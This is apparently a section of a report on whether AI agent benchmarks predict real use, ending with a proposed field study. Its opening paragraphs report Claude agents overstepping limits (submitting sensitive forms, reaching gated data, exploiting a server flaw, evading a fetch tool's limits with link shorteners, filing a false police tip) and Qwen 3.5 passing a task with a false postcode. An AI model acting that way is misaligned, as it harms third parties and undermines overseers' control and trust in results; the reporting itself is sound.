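An agent can also do something the user didn't want, or that harms someone else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms it shouldn't have, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for retrieving web pages.

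In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

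The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed it had never reached them for investigation.

A grader that only checked whether the agent completed and sent the form would have passed this attempt. A higher success rate would not have prevented the harm, because the harm came from doing the task.

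Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete the task as given. Working around restrictions can raise a benchmark score if the grader doesn't check how the agent got its result. For example, Qwen 3.5 passed ClawBench's car insurance task by using a false postcode. An agent that stopped and reported that the site didn't serve Toronto would probably have failed.

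Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified by October had minimal real-world impact. It describes examples from its own tests and internal use and doesn't give a rate, so they don't show how often customers' agents do such things. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behavior.

Benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare harm. If an agent takes a harmful action in a fraction h of attempts, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − h)^n. With h = 1% and n = 300, the size of Online-Mind2Web, that chance is about 5%. An agent that takes no harmful action on all 300 tasks could therefore still take one in nearly 1% of attempts. At that rate, an agent handling a million requests a week would take a harmful action in about 10,000 of them.

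### A study that would test the prediction

To find out whether benchmarks predict real use, researchers would have to compare agents' benchmark scores with their success rates on real requests. They would choose perhaps 20 agents, freeze the model and harness of each, and publish its benchmark scores and a predicted success rate before collecting any real-use results. If they published later, they could choose whichever benchmark happened to match the results.

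The requests should come from a broad group of users doing their ordinary work. Researchers should assign these requests to agents at random, because if users choose their own agents, one agent may look better because its users ask for easier things. Several agents can attempt the same task if it only involves reading, but only one should place a real order. Users would also need to record the jobs they considered giving to an agent but kept for themselves, since no usage log includes them.

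The user and the researchers would write down what counts as success before the agent starts. Huang and colleagues do this without prescribing an answer, so any suitable backpack can pass. Users sometimes change their minds partway through a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising a browser agent, adjusts the criteria to match and judges whether the person and the agent together got the task right. A field study could do the same if it logged each change before anyone saw the result.

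Auditors who don't know which agent did the work would then check the outcome itself, such as the order in the shop's records or the document in the user's account. They would have to check quickly. When Huang and colleagues regraded identical outputs after 30 days, the average score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4% because the supporting web pages had changed. The auditors would also record the user's time, the cost, any help the user gave, and any unwanted action. Blocked and interrupted attempts would stay in the results under their own labels. In *EverydayBench*, by contrast, interrupted attempts don't count, and the testers rerun them until one finishes cleanly.

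With 400 requests per agent, the margin of error on each agent's field success rate would be at most about 5 percentage points. Testing 20 agents would then require auditing 8,000 attempts, more than four times the number that people graded for the original Online-Mind2Web comparison. The number of agents also limits how precisely we can estimate the correlation between benchmark scores and field success. If the measured correlation were 0.7, the plausible range would be about 0.37 to 0.87 with 20 agents and 0.52 to 0.82 with 50.

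A high correlation would support using the benchmark to rank agents. To test whether the benchmark also predicts how often agents succeed, the researchers would compare each published prediction with the audited rate and calculate the average error. They could do this for both the raw scores and scores reweighted to the users' mix of tasks. A useful benchmark should at least predict success rates more accurately than a forecast that assigns every agent the same rate.

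The companies that run agents have the most data for such a study, but they would find the audits difficult. Yang and colleagues protected users' privacy by having software classify reworded descriptions of the requests, without the users' names or email addresses. An auditor would need to see a document to confirm that the agent edited the right one, so users would have to agree to much closer inspection. Those who agree may have less sensitive requests, so the results might not hold for banking or medical tasks.
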